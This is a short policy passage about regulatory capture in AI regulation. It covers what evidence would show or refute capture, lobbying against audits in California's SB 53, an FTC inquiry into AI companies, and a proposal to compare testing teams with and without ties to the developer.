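Regulatory capture is easy to allege because companies often get some of what they want. According to the same study, a rule that matches one group's wishes doesn't prove capture, since the group may have been right. Stronger evidence would be a rule that burdens small firms whose products pose little danger, together with internal documents showing that large companies sought it for that reason. Companies can also capture policy by weakening it. Lobbying helped remove compulsory audits from California's SB 53, which fits this pattern better than the claim that safety laws are meant to shut out small rivals.

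Evidence against capture would include rules that the largest firms opposed, penalties that they paid, and support for those rules from researchers without company funding. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which it disclosed on 30 September, is some evidence against capture, but the FTC's chair had already criticised the companies' safety campaign and may have political reasons for pursuing them.

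The best test of whether company funding influences research would be to compare studies of the same question with and without it. Scholars who made a similar comparison for tobacco found that opponents of federal rules relied more on sources with conflicts of interest than supporters did. Governments could do this for AI by giving the same model and budget to two teams of testers, one with ties to the developer and one without, and publishing both results.
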